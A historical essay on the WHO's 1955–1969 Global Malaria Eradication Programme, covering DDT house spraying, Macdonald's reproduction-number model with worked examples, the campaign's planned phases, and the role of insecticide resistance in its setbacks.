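# Why the Global Malaria Eradication Programme of 1955–1969 Failed

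## Malaria, DDT and the decision of 1955

In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began the Global Malaria Eradication Programme, an attempt to end malaria everywhere in the world. Its main tool was the insecticide DDT, which workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses, where it kept killing mosquitoes for months. In 1969 WHO's member states accepted that many countries could not reach the goal with the means they had. By then malaria had disappeared permanently from many regions but had returned in others, sometimes as an epidemic (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011, *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*).

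### The disease and the words for fighting it

Malaria is a fever caused by single-celled parasites of the genus *Plasmodium*. The parasites pass between people and mosquitoes and never live in the open environment. Only female mosquitoes of the genus *Anopheles* carry them. A female needs blood to produce her eggs and feeds every third or fourth day. When she bites an infected person, she takes in parasites, which develop in her stomach, move to her salivary glands, and enter someone she bites later. Malariologists call such a mosquito a vector. An infected person can pass the parasite on without feeling ill.

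Scientists worked out what causes malaria and how it spreads in about twenty years. The French army doctor Alphonse Laveran saw the parasite in a patient's blood in Algeria in 1880, the British army doctor Ronald Ross proved in India in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit it, and three Italians showed in 1899 that only *Anopheles* mosquitoes could do so (Thellier, Gemegah and Tantaoui, *Global Fight against Malaria*, 2024). At that time people also caught malaria outside the tropics, including in the Thames estuary and on the Baltic coast of Sweden, and it threatened the populations of about half the earth's surface. Between 1900 and 1950 it killed an estimated two to three million people a year.

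Several species of *Plasmodium* infect people, and the differences between them mattered for eradication. *Plasmodium falciparum* is the deadliest and today causes more than 90 percent of malaria deaths. *Plasmodium vivax* can make people very ill but seldom kills them unless they also have another disease. The parasites also differ in how long they survive in an untreated person. Filiberto Malagón's *Malaria eradication in Mexico* (2008) gives six months to a year for *falciparum*, a year to a year and a half (sometimes more) for *vivax*, and ten to forty years for the rarer and milder *Plasmodium malariae*. In Mexico in 1958, 85 percent of infections were *vivax*. Planners could therefore expect most infections to die out by themselves if mosquitoes stopped passing the parasite on for long enough.

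Control means reducing malaria without ending its transmission, through measures that continue indefinitely. Elimination means ending local transmission in one country or region, and eradication means ending transmission worldwide. In the 1950s, people used "eradication" for both of the last two, so they might write about the eradication of malaria from Greece or Venezuela.

A health service that practises malaria control pays for it every year and counts a large fall in cases as success. An eradication campaign is supposed to finish. When WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria designed the programme in 1956, it defined eradication as "a campaign limited in time", carried out so perfectly that transmission would not resume once the campaign stopped. By that definition, a country that runs out of money after getting rid of nearly all its malaria has not achieved eradication, and it may have to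 start again.

### Campaign or policy

Ross's discovery settled how people caught malaria and started a long argument about what to do about it. Nájera and colleagues divide early twentieth-century experts into two rough camps. Ross himself, the American army doctor William Gorgas and the Scottish physician Malcolm Watson wanted large campaigns to solve the problem quickly by attacking mosquitoes or giving drugs to whole populations. The Malaria Commission of the League of Nations, together with the Italian and Dutch schools of malariology, wanted each locality to build up treatment of the sick and sanitation at its own pace. They expected malaria to recede slowly as health and the economy improved.

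The first camp had the more spectacular results. Gorgas ran the sanitary work during the building of the Panama Canal, and Watson protected plantation workers in Malaya. Accounts of how much they achieved differ. Nájera and colleagues credit the Panama work with interrupting malaria transmission, whereas Litsios (2020), in *The World Health Organization's changing goals and expectations concerning malaria, 1948-2019*, describes a steady decline over ten years in a zone where malaria persisted. Litsios, a retired WHO scientist, adds that neither man eliminated malaria permanently, and that both had budgets orders of magnitude larger than most colonies or poor countries could hope for. A canal company or a rubber estate had good reasons to pay that much per worker, but nobody was going to pay it to protect villages.

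The second camp's view prevailed through the 1930s, at least among people who thought about the rural tropics. A League of Nations conference in Johannesburg in 1935 saw no hope of applying medical research across Africa without social reforms. Another, at Bandoeng in the Dutch East Indies in 1937, recommended free quinine (the old remedy from cinchona bark), help from villagers, and cheap methods that took time rather than money. It also warned against a standard malaria programme for the whole Far East. Paul Russell chaired its malaria group. He was a malariologist at the Rockefeller Foundation, the American philanthropy that then ran much of the world's international health work. Russell had concluded from his years in the Philippines that malaria control in the rural tropics was an unsolved problem and that governments needed inexpensive programmes they could keep up for decades. By 1955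 he was one of the chief advocates of a quick worldwide campaign.

In 1939 the malariologist Boyd summed up the prevailing opinion when he wrote that malaria control "should not be a campaign, it should be a policy ...". He argued that sporadic effort could neither achieve nor maintain control.

Eradication had a poor reputation by then, mostly because of yellow fever. The Rockefeller Foundation had set out in 1915 to rid the Americas of the disease, and for eleven months in 1927 and 1928 nobody on the continent recorded a case. Then it broke out in Rio de Janeiro. Researchers later found that forest animals carried the virus, so the goal had been impossible from the start. Fred Soper, who took over the foundation's yellow fever work in Brazil in 1930, just after the campaign collapsed, told this story in a 1959 lecture, *Rehabilitation of the Eradication Concept in Prevention of Communicable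 Diseases*.

Soper's inspectors followed fixed itineraries through mapped zones and were constantly checked. By 1933 they had removed the town mosquito that carries yellow fever from many of the coastal cities of northeast Brazil. Nobody had planned this, and Soper called it "a free ride", a by-product of careful administration. *Anopheles gambiae*, Africa's most effective malaria vector, was a larger test. It turned up in the Brazilian port of Natal in 1930 and caused catastrophic epidemics inland in 1938. Soper's men dusted every pool where it might breed with Paris green, a poison for mosquito larvae, and in less than two years the species had vanished from the Western Hemisphere. Workers using the same methods cleared it from Egypt by February 1945. Soper said that eradication then "became once more a respectable term".

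The Brazilian campaign was a real achievement, but its admirers came to overestimate how much it proved about malaria. *Anopheles gambiae* had only recently arrived in Brazil and was living near the limit of the conditions it could tolerate. By Soper's own account, it bred in shallow sunlit pools where inspectors easily found the larvae, and the adults always rested indoors. Removing a newly arrived, easily found mosquito from one part of a continent is a different task from ending malaria where the local mosquitoes have always carried it.

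### What DDT changed

Mosquitoes that have fed on a sleeping person often settle on a nearby wall, and in the 1930s some malaria workers began to kill them there by spraying pyrethrum, an insecticide made from flowers. This worked, but they had to spray every week. In 1939 the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered that DDT, a compound first made in 1874, killed insects, and the US Army used it against malaria during the Second World War. Houses needed spraying with DDT only once or twice a year, so a health service could reach scattered villages as well as plantations and barracks. According to a WHO paper of 1947, the people this spraying protected could afford it.

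Enthusiasm for DDT spread fast. In the spring of 1945 the Venezuelan malariologist Arnoldo Gabaldón heard in Washington how DDT was helping American troops in the Pacific, and went home to organise a national campaign. Time's *Men in Green* reported that after two years of spraying his workers had cleared mosquitoes from 200,000 houses and nearly wiped out malaria in a third of the country.

Field trials elsewhere in the late 1940s and early 1950s showed that spraying could interrupt transmission altogether, and that malaria did not necessarily return when the spraying stopped. The second finding made eradication conceivable. If a country could stop spraying without losing its gains, it would not have to pay for DDT indefinitely, and Boyd's long-term programme began to look like a permanent expense for a problem that could be eliminated. George Macdonald, a British malariologist, supported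 the idea with a mathematical model in which killing adult mosquitoes was far more effective than merely reducing their numbers. Nájera and colleagues stress, however, that the early successes came from a narrow range of places and conditions, and that the planners extrapolated from them to the rest of the world.

DDT also shifted the balance between the two old camps for reasons that had little to do with mosquitoes. The *Review of A History of Global Health* reports the historian Randall Packard's view that technologies like DDT offered the prospect of transforming a population's health without the messy social and economic reforms that development requires. Older methods of control had depended on communities and other parts of the health service, whereas spraying depended on a strong central organisation that could get insecticide, lorries and trained men to every house on schedule. As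 early as 1945, before WHO existed, Russell wrote that the greatest social obstacle to preventing malaria was the lack of suitable organisations to do it.

A second difficulty appeared in 1951, when workers in Greece found mosquitoes that DDT no longer killed.

### How the Assembly came to vote

The proposal that reached Mexico City in May 1955 had already been through several committees, and a few men had pushed it through most of them. Soper had become director of the Pan American Sanitary Bureau, the health agency of the American republics, in 1947. In 1950 he obtained a recommendation that the Bureau help its members eradicate malaria, but little came of it. He later admitted that the Bureau was too small to lead and that many national malaria chiefs would not concede that their own efforts were inadequate. A 1954 survey showed hardly any progress, and it coincided with reports of resistant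 mosquitoes and of malaria returning to areas that had seemed safe. That October the Pan American Sanitary Conference declared eradication an emergency need and voted $100,000 to begin. PAHO's *Resolutions of the 14th Pan American Sanitary Conference (CSP14)* includes the item "Eradication of malaria in the Americas".

Soper called the developments that followed "startling". In January 1955 the president of Mexico authorised his health minister to arrange financing for a national campaign. In March the board of UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, considered Mexico's appeal for help and asked for a joint meeting with WHO on whether to support malaria eradication in general. The joint committee approved in May. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, took up the question almost immediately afterwards.

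WHO's leadership had changed in the meantime. Its first director-general, Brock Chisholm, was a psychiatrist who had once said that a single cultural anthropologist was worth a hundred malaria teams, a remark Russell noted in his diary with some scorn. Chisholm did not seek a second term, and Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian malariologist, succeeded him in 1953. Soper had hired Candau for the *gambiae* campaign and later helped him study at Johns Hopkins University. Litsios reports a claim that Soper played a vital part in Candau's election. Litsios also cites the historian John Farley for the view that malariologists unseated Chisholm by campaigning on a promise of eradication, but offers this only as a possible explanation. The friendship between Soper and Candau is well attested. In January 1955 Candau was already advising member states to eradicate malaria as fast as possible, before resistance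 to DDT could spread.

Russell spoke for the proposal at the Assembly, telling the delegates that "a campaign for world-wide malaria eradication was already under way", whatever WHO decided. This was something of an exaggeration, since the campaign under way was in the Americas. But it meant that the delegates could no longer delay eradication until someone had tested it in places where malaria was harder to eliminate. They could only decide whether WHO would take part.

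The promoters had political arguments as well as medical ones. Russell warned that malaria could predispose a community to "political germs that can delay and destroy freedom", by which he meant communism. According to NYU DRI's *Malaria, past and present* (2011), he had promised the Eisenhower administration that spray teams would befriend wavering Cold War allies, open up fertile land and stimulate demand for American products. Over time, the economic argument shifted from the damage malaria did to affected countries towards the price of their exports. Time's *The War on Anopheles* told American readers that malaria abroad imposed a "hidden tax" on them, estimated at $350 million, and that Indian farm workers used to lose 170 million working days a year to the disease.

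Cueto (2013), in *La salud internacional y la Guerra Fría*, a history of the Mexican campaign, finds the same mixture of motives throughout American health aid. State Department officials argued that people living at subsistence level could not buy American manufactured goods, and that disease and poverty gave communists an opportunity. They also liked working through the United Nations, because newly independent countries preferred its help to a superpower's. Between 1949 and 1953 the Soviet Union and several other communist countries withdrew from WHO, which they regarded as a tool of American policy.

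It is less clear how far such motives explain the vote, because much of Cueto's evidence about American officials dates from 1956 or later, and Soper also places the decisive American commitment in 1956, a year after the Assembly. The Cold War seems to explain the programme's funding better than it explains the vote. Some delegations had seen DDT work. According to a regional WHO paper, the countries of the Eastern Mediterranean gave the resolution full support because of successful trials in Egyptian oases and in groups of villages in Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria.

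### The objections, and what WHO was allowed to do

The Assembly approved the programme by an overwhelming majority, but some members first raised serious doubts. They questioned whether anyone could eradicate malaria in vast areas with poor roads, harsh conditions and no public health system. They thought that governments had little idea of what a campaign would cost. They also warned of the danger of starting a campaign and then failing. People who survive repeated infections acquire some immunity, which they lose when infections stop, so if spraying broke down after some years, malaria could return to a population less able to withstand it than before. One of the main objections concerned tropical Africa, where nobody knew how to interrupt transmission.

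Advocates replied that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT, so the world had to act before it lost its best weapon. They also argued that eradication would cost less than control in the long run, because control never ends. Neither argument really answers the objections. Resistance is a reason to hurry if eradication is feasible, but it does not show that eradication is feasible in a roadless district without clinics. Eradication also saves money only if the campaign is completed. A country that sprayed every house for years without eliminating malaria would still have to pay for control. The critics of 1955 lost heavily, perhaps because they had no equally appealing alternative, but they had identified several of the problems that the programme later met.

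A majority of the Assembly supported eradication but not giving WHO command of it. Twenty-eight countries had submitted a draft resolution that would have made WHO the "directing and coordinating authority" of the campaign, but the Assembly removed that role. Under the final resolution, WHO would give technical advice and coordinate resources, and a new fund, the Malaria Special Account, would receive voluntary contributions from governments and private donors. Each government would run its own campaign, with its own staff and largely at its own expense. Five years later, WHO's *Malaria Eradication Programmes in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* (1960) still described the organisation's work as stimulating, coordinating and advising. WHO had thus taken on a goal that required near-perfect work in every malarious country, without the power to order any of them to do it.

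### Timeline to 1969

Most of these dates follow Nájera and colleagues.

- 1951: Workers in Greece report the first malaria mosquitoes resistant to DDT.
- October 1954: The American republics declare malaria eradication an emergency need.
- May 1955: The Eighth World Health Assembly, in Mexico City, adopts worldwide eradication as its goal.
- 1956: WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria sets out the design of the campaign. The United States decides to sponsor it.
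- 1960: Researchers confirm that some *falciparum* parasites survive chloroquine, the main drug against malaria.
- 1962: WHO, having recognised that campaigns need a working health service behind them, sets up a "pre-eradication programme", mainly for Africa.
- 1963: The United States stops paying into the Malaria Special Account.
- 1967: The Assembly asks for a re-examination of the strategy, as more areas go back from searching for the last cases to spraying every house.
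- 1968–1969: Epidemic malaria returns to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), until then a model for the training of malariologists.
- 24 July 1969: The 22nd World Health Assembly, meeting in Boston, adopts the World Health Assembly's *Re-examination of the Global Strategy of Malaria Eradication* (1969). It keeps eradication as the ultimate goal and accepts control as a valid step where eradication does not yet seem feasible.

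## How spraying houses was meant to end transmission

A mosquito that enters a house at night usually bites first and then rests on a wall. DDT on that wall does little for the person she has just bitten, but it protects the people she would have bitten over the following weeks. George Macdonald, the British malariologist whose model had strengthened the case for eradication, calculated that this delayed protection was large.

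### Macdonald's formula

Ronald Ross had already used mathematical models, published in 1908 and 1911, to argue that malaria could be ended without killing every mosquito. Below a certain number of mosquitoes per person, each case leads to less than one new case, and the disease dies out. But Ross thought mainly about destroying larvae, and his models left out how long an adult mosquito lives and how often she feeds. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) describes how Macdonald addressed these omissions by collecting half a century of field data on how long mosquitoes survive, how often they bite, and how temperature affects the parasite's growth inside them. In 1952 he published his main finding, that the lifespan of mosquitoes matters far more than their number. He then took the idea of how fast a population replaces itself from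 demography and applied it to infections.

This is the basic reproduction number, R0: the average number of new human cases that one case causes when nobody is immune and nobody does anything about malaria. If R0 is above 1, malaria can persist. If a campaign pushes the number below 1 and holds it there, malaria fades away. In the notation now in common use,

R0 = m a² b c pⁿ / (−r ln p)

where

- m is the number of adult female mosquitoes per person;
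- a is the number of times a mosquito bites a person per day;
- b is the share of bites by infectious mosquitoes that infect the person;
- c is the share of bites on infected people that infect the mosquito;
- p is the probability that a mosquito survives a given day;
- n is the number of days the parasite must develop inside the mosquito before she can pass it on;
- r is the daily rate at which infected people recover, so that 1/r is the average length of an infection in days;
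- ln p is the natural logarithm of p. It is negative, and 1/(−ln p) is the number of days that an average mosquito still has to live.

The formula follows one infection from a person, through mosquitoes, to other people. Suppose someone has just caught malaria in a village with two mosquitoes per person (m = 2), each biting a person about every third day (a = 0.3). Half the bites on an infected person infect the mosquito, and half the bites by an infectious mosquito infect a person (b = c = 0.5). The infection lasts 200 days on average (r = 0.005). These illustrative values lie within the ranges that *Mathematical models of malaria* gives from the literature.

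Mosquitoes bite our patient 0.6 times a day, and half of those bites infect the mosquito, so he infects 60 mosquitoes over 200 days. Most of them die before the parasite matures, which takes about ten days (n = 10). If nine in ten mosquitoes survive each day (p = 0.9), then 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, survive all ten days, which leaves 21 that can pass the parasite on. Each of these lives another nine and a half days on average, bites nearly three people in that time and infects between one and two of them. Together they cause about 30 new cases, so R0 is about 30. The biting rate a appears twice in the formula because a mosquito has to bite once to pick up the parasite and again to pass it on.

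If draining a marsh halves the number of mosquitoes, R0 falls from 30 to 15, and malaria continues much as before.

If instead the number of mosquitoes stays the same but only seven in ten survive each day, less than 3 percent of infected mosquitoes live through the ten days, so fewer than two of the original 60 become dangerous. That alone cuts transmission about twelvefold. The survivors also die sooner, after less than three more days instead of nine and a half, which cuts transmission by a further factor of 3.4. Together these changes reduce R0 about 42-fold, from 30 to 0.7, and malaria can no longer sustain itself. The village would have to get rid of nearly 98 percent of its mosquitoes to achieve the same reduction through numbers alone.

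The calculation probably understates the effect of killing adults because it holds m constant. If the same number of mosquitoes hatch but die sooner, fewer will be alive at any moment.

### Why the bedroom wall

Draining and larvicide reduce m, screens and bed nets reduce a, and drugs that cure people raise r. Because the terms multiply, a campaign that combined these measures would gain from each. But in the example p is raised to the tenth power and a only to the second, and before DDT nobody had an affordable way to lower p across a countryside.

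Spraying lowers p, the mosquito's daily chance of survival, by killing her when she enters houses to feed. She feeds every few days, so she normally has to enter houses several more times between picking up the parasite and becoming able to pass it on. If she feeds every third day, sprayed walls have to kill only a little over half of the mosquitoes at each visit to reduce p from 0.9 to 0.7. The insecticide therefore didn't have to be perfect, as long as mosquitoes kept coming back into contact with it. Only older mosquitoes can transmit malaria, and they are the ones that have entered sprayed houses most often.

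Macdonald presented this result in 1956 as a theoretical justification for using DDT to eradicate malaria. It explained well why spraying had been so successful, but it had less support as a forecast because the early successes came before it. According to Smith and colleagues, the first study to measure mosquitoes' capacity to transmit malaria, estimate DDT's effect on it, and compare the changes the theory predicted with those that occurred came in 1969, the year the programme retreated.

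Macdonald also concentrated on campaigns that cut transmission drastically. Another WHO mathematician, Moshkovsky, examined what happens when spraying reduces transmission without stopping it, but only in 1964, when campaigns had been running for years.

Models of this kind also assume that mosquitoes bite everyone equally often, that nobody moves in or out, that only one mosquito species carries malaria, and that a mosquito's chance of dying is the same at every age. Scientists need such assumptions to see which quantities matter, but the assumptions cause more trouble when a government wants to know whether it has ended transmission. If the families beside a swamp receive most of the bites, R0 can average below 1 across a district and still be well above 1 among those families.

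Temperature also makes a large difference. Where nights are cool and the parasite needs 20 days in the mosquito instead of ten, the same fall in daily survival cuts R0 more than 500-fold, and R0 starts from a lower level. According to Time, the early campaigns that encouraged the change of goal were in Sardinia, mainland Italy, Greece and Chile. The first three lie well outside the tropics, and the formula gives some reason to think that transmission was easier to stop by spraying there than in a hot lowland.

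Macdonald knew that malaria was easier to control in some places than in others. The abstract of his 1956 article, *Epidemiological basis of malaria control*, stresses the need to measure the reproduction number, R0, and describes malaria in equatorial Africa as lacking the "ready amenability to control" common elsewhere. R0 there can be so high that even a very large cut leaves it above 1.

### The Expert Committee's plan

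Macdonald was rapporteur, responsible for the written record, when WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria designed the programme in 1956. The committee's sixth report, which set out the design, defined eradication as two tasks. A country had to end transmission and achieve "the elimination of the reservoir of infective cases", meaning the people who still carried parasites that a mosquito could pick up. Spraying could directly accomplish only the first task. The second depended on carriers recovering or being treated.

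Specialists argued fiercely over the exact meaning of "eradication" during the programme, even though the definition seems precise (Cohen, Moonen and colleagues, *How absolute is zero?*, 2010). Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody can forecast the money and staff a campaign needs without clearly defining where it ends.

The committee divided a national campaign into four phases: preparation, attack, consolidation and maintenance. *The malaria eradication campaign in Colombia, 1959-1979* gives five to eight years as the planned total. Sources differ slightly on the length of individual phases. Smith and colleagues give three to five years for the attack phase, while a UNICEF regional director quoted by Nájera and colleagues told his board to expect four or five years of campaigning and then three of consolidation. India allowed eight years for all four phases when it began in 1958, according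 to the Government of India's *Report of the Special Committee on the Preparation for Entry*.

In the preparatory phase, a government had to find out where its malaria was, how much there was, and in which months people caught it. Colombia did this between 1954 and 1956 and found that 83 percent of its territory was malarious and that 9.3 million people, 65 percent of the population, were at risk. It then set up a malaria eradication service, divided the territory into 16 operating zones, and planned what supplies it would need.

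A government also had to give the campaign unusual freedom from the rest of the civil service. WHO's 1960 paper on the Eastern Mediterranean recommended that a minister or a special board have full power over staff and money, including the power to dismiss people and to pay good staff enough to keep them. Ordinary procedures were too slow for work that had to reach each village before the malaria season. Legislatures were supposed to commit money several years in advance. Iran, for example, set aside 950 million rials for five years of operations.

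In the attack phase, teams were to spray every house in every malarious area, on schedule, year after year. To do this, they first mapped each village and hamlet and numbered the houses and huts. Entomologists followed to test whether mosquitoes were still susceptible to the insecticide and how long it kept killing them.

Spraying was a large undertaking even in countries of moderate size. *The Six-Year Philippine-American Malaria Control Program* describes a scheme of 1953–1958 to spray every house in malarious areas for at least three years running, which meant about a million houses and more than four million sprayings. The scheme aimed to reduce malaria to an insignificant level rather than eradicate it. Iran had about 40,000 potentially malarious villages with some 12 million inhabitants, and WHO's *Report on the Advisory Meeting on Malaria Eradication* (1956) shows that Iran's teams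 had sprayed about 16,000 of those villages in 1955.

The need for total coverage follows from the arithmetic. If the team skips one house in five at random in the village where spraying cut R0 from 30 to 0.7, mosquitoes escape the insecticide on a fifth of their visits. Their daily survival rises only from 0.70 to 0.75, but R0 goes back up to about 1.7, and malaria persists. If the skipped houses are all in one remote hamlet, the result is worse for the people there, because R0 in the hamlet is still 30. Spraying 80 percent of houses is a reasonable achievement for a control programme, but an eradication programme with the same coverage may have to keep spraying indefinitely.

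In the consolidation phase, surveillance replaced spraying. Workers were to visit homes to look for people with fever, clinics were to report suspected cases, and laboratories were to examine blood from both groups. The search was meant to intensify as cases fell to "manageable proportions", a phrase that campaign managers found too vague to use. The committee later gave them numerical thresholds for when to stop spraying, though *Measuring malaria endemicity from intense to interrupted transmission* notes that specialists never universally accepted the programme's measures.

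Surveillance, the search for cases, had to begin before spraying ended. Six Middle Eastern governments agreed on this at a meeting in Athens in June 1956, which members of the Expert Committee attended. By 1960 WHO was recommending an overlap of at least two years, because experience had shown that surveillance services took a long time to become efficient. Each agent would cover a fixed population every month.

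Maintenance was the period after local malaria had gone. The special service would hand over to the ordinary health service, which would then have to recognise malaria brought in by travellers and stop its spread. In April 1963, only five years after starting its campaign, India appointed a committee under its director general of health services to work out what the country's primary health centres would need for this.

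### Why spraying could stop

The plan was to end transmission without killing every *Anopheles* in a country, which malaria workers had long known was impossible. Mosquitoes hatch free of malaria parasites and can only get them from an infected person, so if no one is infected, their bites cannot give anyone malaria. *Malaria control and eradication in Taiwan* (1958) reports, for example, that five years of intensive spraying reduced illness from malaria to a very low level, although the main vector was still widespread and some pockets of infection remained.

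So the length of the attack phase depended on how long people stay infected. The table shows roughly what share of infections would remain if they lasted 200 days on average, as in the example above. The left-hand column gives the number of new cases each case still causes during spraying. The calculation ignores the days the parasite spends in the mosquito.

| New cases per case during spraying | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
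|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 69% | 58% | 48% |

If spraying stops transmission completely in a district with 100,000 infected people, about 70 will still be infected after four years, few enough that a competent surveillance service might find them. If each case still causes 0.9 new ones, malaria is declining, but 48,000 people will still be infected at the end of the planned four years. Getting just below one new case per existing case is therefore not enough. Elimination on a practical timescale requires fewer than 0.5, according to Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013) in *A sticky situation*.

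These figures also explain the plan's financial appeal. In 1956 Iran's planners estimated that eradication would cost about 45 US cents per protected person a year, against 35 cents for their existing control work. They expected to pay the higher price for five years. If all spending had then stopped, eradication would have become cheaper overall than continued control in the seventh year. In practice surveillance would postpone that date, and WHO acknowledged in 1960 that supervising the search for cases was expensive.

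Stopping spraying was nonetheless risky in theory. Once the insecticide wears off, mosquitoes live their normal lifespan again, and R0 in our village returns to 30 among people who are losing their immunity. One carrier whom the surveillance workers have missed, or one infected labourer from across the border, could then restart transmission.

Countries that eliminated malaria have kept it out more easily than the theory predicted. Smith and colleagues found that only four of 50 successful national programmes were followed by a resurgence, although travellers kept bringing the parasite in. They estimate that transmission potential in such countries has fallen at least 50-fold since malaria was endemic. Prompt treatment by health services accounts for some of this fall, and growing wealth and better housing may account for more. The finding supports the planners' belief that a country could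 stop spraying for good. It is weaker evidence that any country could reach that point, because those that succeeded were generally richer and had less malaria to begin with.

### What had to go right

The plan depended on mosquitoes resting on sprayed walls. Time reported that WHO, other international bodies and 60 governments were basing a $500 million campaign on "this detail of mosquito behavior". Some vectors, however, avoided the walls. In the calculation, a mosquito that bites indoors and flies straight out again, or one that feeds and rests outside, counts the same as one in an unsprayed house. If a fifth of visits end without contact with the insecticide, R0 in the example rises back above 1, however thoroughly the team has sprayed.

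The insecticide also had to remain potent on mud, straw or plaster until the next round of spraying, and the mosquitoes had to remain susceptible to it. The delegates in Athens knew that neither was certain. Their Greek host offered to arrange a visit to villages in the south where people had reported resistance, and the meeting asked for standard tests of both resistance and the amount of insecticide on walls. As in the Assembly debate, the plan was to deal with these risks by moving quickly.

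Spraying teams had to be able to reach every house, which depended on roads and lorries and on whether people lived in fixed houses. Syria planned special studies of its nomads, and the Athens meeting discussed nomadism and migration, as well as rice growing, which creates breeding places for mosquitoes. Spraying was also seasonal work, and by 1960 WHO was reporting that programmes lost many experienced spraymen each year and trained their replacements poorly, which had lowered the standard of spraying in many areas. Even a team that visited every mapped house could leave some walls without an effective dose of insecticide.

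Surveillance had to find the remaining cases. This became harder as spraying reduced infections, because workers had to collect more blood samples for each infection they found. Carriers who felt well would never visit a clinic. A laboratory technician who missed a parasite, or a supervisor who never traced where a patient had caught malaria, could undo some of the spray teams' work without anyone noticing for months.

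A country's success also depended on its neighbours eliminating malaria. Smith and colleagues explain that the programme gave little priority to planning for imported malaria after elimination, since most countries could assume that those around them would soon be free of it as well. The governments at Athens proposed that officials of neighbouring countries meet regularly and synchronise their border campaigns at least three months before each season. But malaria services could not control when people crossed borders. Tunisia had good roads, dispensaries all over the country and few places where the vectors bred, yet its plan allowed fifteen years, about twice the usual time, partly for lack of money and partly because of refugees from the war in Algeria.

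## Resistance to insecticides and to chloroquine

DDT kills an insect by forcing open the sodium channels in its nerves, which then fire until the insect goes into spasms and dies. Some mosquitoes carry mutations that protect them, either by changing the shape of the channel so that DDT affects it less or by making the mosquito produce more of the enzymes that break DDT down. These mutations give little advantage until people start spraying. Once every house in an area has DDT on its walls, the mosquitoes that carry them survive more often than the rest and lay more of the eggs for the next generation.

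### How quickly survivors take over

Suppose one mosquito in a million is resistant when spraying begins, and resistant mosquitoes leave twice as many offspring as the others. Their share roughly doubles with each generation. After ten generations, about a year in a warm climate, one mosquito in a thousand is resistant, and an entomologist who tests a few hundred will probably find none. After another ten generations, half of all mosquitoes are resistant.

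The advantage may well be smaller, since a mosquito can lay several batches of eggs before a sprayed wall kills her. If resistant mosquitoes leave only 20 percent more offspring, they need about 76 generations, or more than seven years, to reach half the population. The arithmetic is more complicated for real mosquitoes, which inherit two copies of each gene, but how fast resistance spreads still depends mainly on the size of this advantage.

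Farmers increased that advantage by spraying DDT on their crops. They used more than 40,000 tonnes a year worldwide between 1950 and 1980, and many malaria mosquitoes breed in or beside fields. *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control* reports that specialists considered farm use a major cause of resistance for this reason. House spraying mainly reaches females that come indoors to feed, whereas insecticide that drains off a field reaches larvae of both sexes. If this runoff kills half the susceptible larvae and none of the resistant ones, the seven years in the example fall to about a year and a half. Cotton growers also had no reason to stop spraying on the date a health ministry set for its last round.

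### Greece, Ceylon and southern Mexico

The resistant mosquitoes that workers found in Greece in 1951 were *Anopheles sacharovi*, which breeds in marshes, ponds and ditches. *Airport Malaria in Non-Endemic Areas* ranks the species as the most efficient malaria vector in southern Europe and the Middle East. Although the first warning about the programme's method came from Greece, the country was also one of the programme's models. According to *On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka*, the planners based their logistics on the results of the Greek campaign.

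Greece eliminated malaria anyway, as did the rest of Europe, although *sacharovi* still lives in the region. Macdonald's formula suggests how this was possible. In the previous section's example village, spraying cut R0 from 30 to 0.7. Spraying doesn't shorten the life of a fully resistant mosquito, so R0 there returns to 1 if just one mosquito in a hundred is fully resistant. In a village with a tenth as many mosquitoes, R0 starts at 3, and about a third of the mosquitoes could be fully resistant before malaria could sustain itself. The same level of resistance can therefore ruin a campaign in one place and make little difference in another. The real thresholds are higher than these, because many resistant mosquitoes still die if they pick up enough insecticide.

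Counts of resistant species are hard to interpret. *Global Status of DDT* states that researchers have reported DDT resistance in more than 50 species of *Anopheles* since 1946. That count includes species with only slight resistance and species that hardly matter for malaria, and it does not show how many were already resistant during the programme. Mosquitoes also became resistant to dieldrin, a related insecticide that some campaigns used.

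Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) shows how hard it is to tell how much damage resistance did. Teams were spraying DDT across the country by 1947. In 1963 Ceylon recorded only 17 cases of malaria, 11 of them imported, so DDT evidently still worked there after 16 years. The government disbanded many spray teams and moved to the consolidation phase in 1964. Cases rose from 1965, and an epidemic in 1967–1968 caused more than 500,000 cases. *Analysis of Historical Trends and Recent Elimination of Malaria from Sri Lanka* attributes the resurgence to complacency and relaxed control measures.

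*Taxonomy, Bio-Ecology and Insecticide Resistance of Anopheline Vectors of Malaria*, by contrast, reports a belief that DDT resistance "contributed in a big way" to the epidemic. But the country's malaria service first detected possible resistance in 1969, in two species, and found it in all the vectors only by 1974. Resistance may have existed before it was detected, and it could have hampered the response once teams resumed spraying. It explains much less convincingly why malaria came back, because by then many houses no longer had fresh DDT on their walls. Resistance was seldom the whole explanation elsewhere either. Writers named it as a cause of only 24 of the 75 resurgences reviewed in *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012).

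Mosquitoes in southern Mexico survived by avoiding contact with the insecticide. Nájera and colleagues report that WHO recognised "problem areas" only in the mid-1960s, after researchers had confirmed this behaviour. Time magazine had described the typical malaria mosquito as resting on a wall both before and after she bites. If DDT irritates a mosquito into leaving before she bites, she does not harm that sleeper, but if she bites and then leaves before picking up a lethal dose, she can go on to infect someone else.

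Avoidance is also easy to miss. In the usual test for resistance, entomologists confine mosquitoes with an insecticide and count how many die. A mosquito that would have flown out of a sprayed bedroom can't leave the test tube, so it dies and they class it as susceptible. A malaria service could therefore have good spraying records and test results while malaria persisted. Entomologists continued to study avoidance for decades afterwards. *DDT, global strategies, and a malaria control crisis in South America* cites studies from 1989 and 1991 of how *Anopheles darlingi* behaves at sprayed walls in Suriname and Amazonia.

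### The argument for haste

Marcolino Candau, WHO's director-general, treated resistance as a reason to start the programme. In a statement for World Health Day, he wrote that insecticides could be used effectively against mosquitoes "for several years", and that an all-out campaign during that time could eradicate malaria. According to New Scientist's *How the world let malaria off the hook*, Paul Russell thought in the 1950s that he had less than a decade before resistance took hold.

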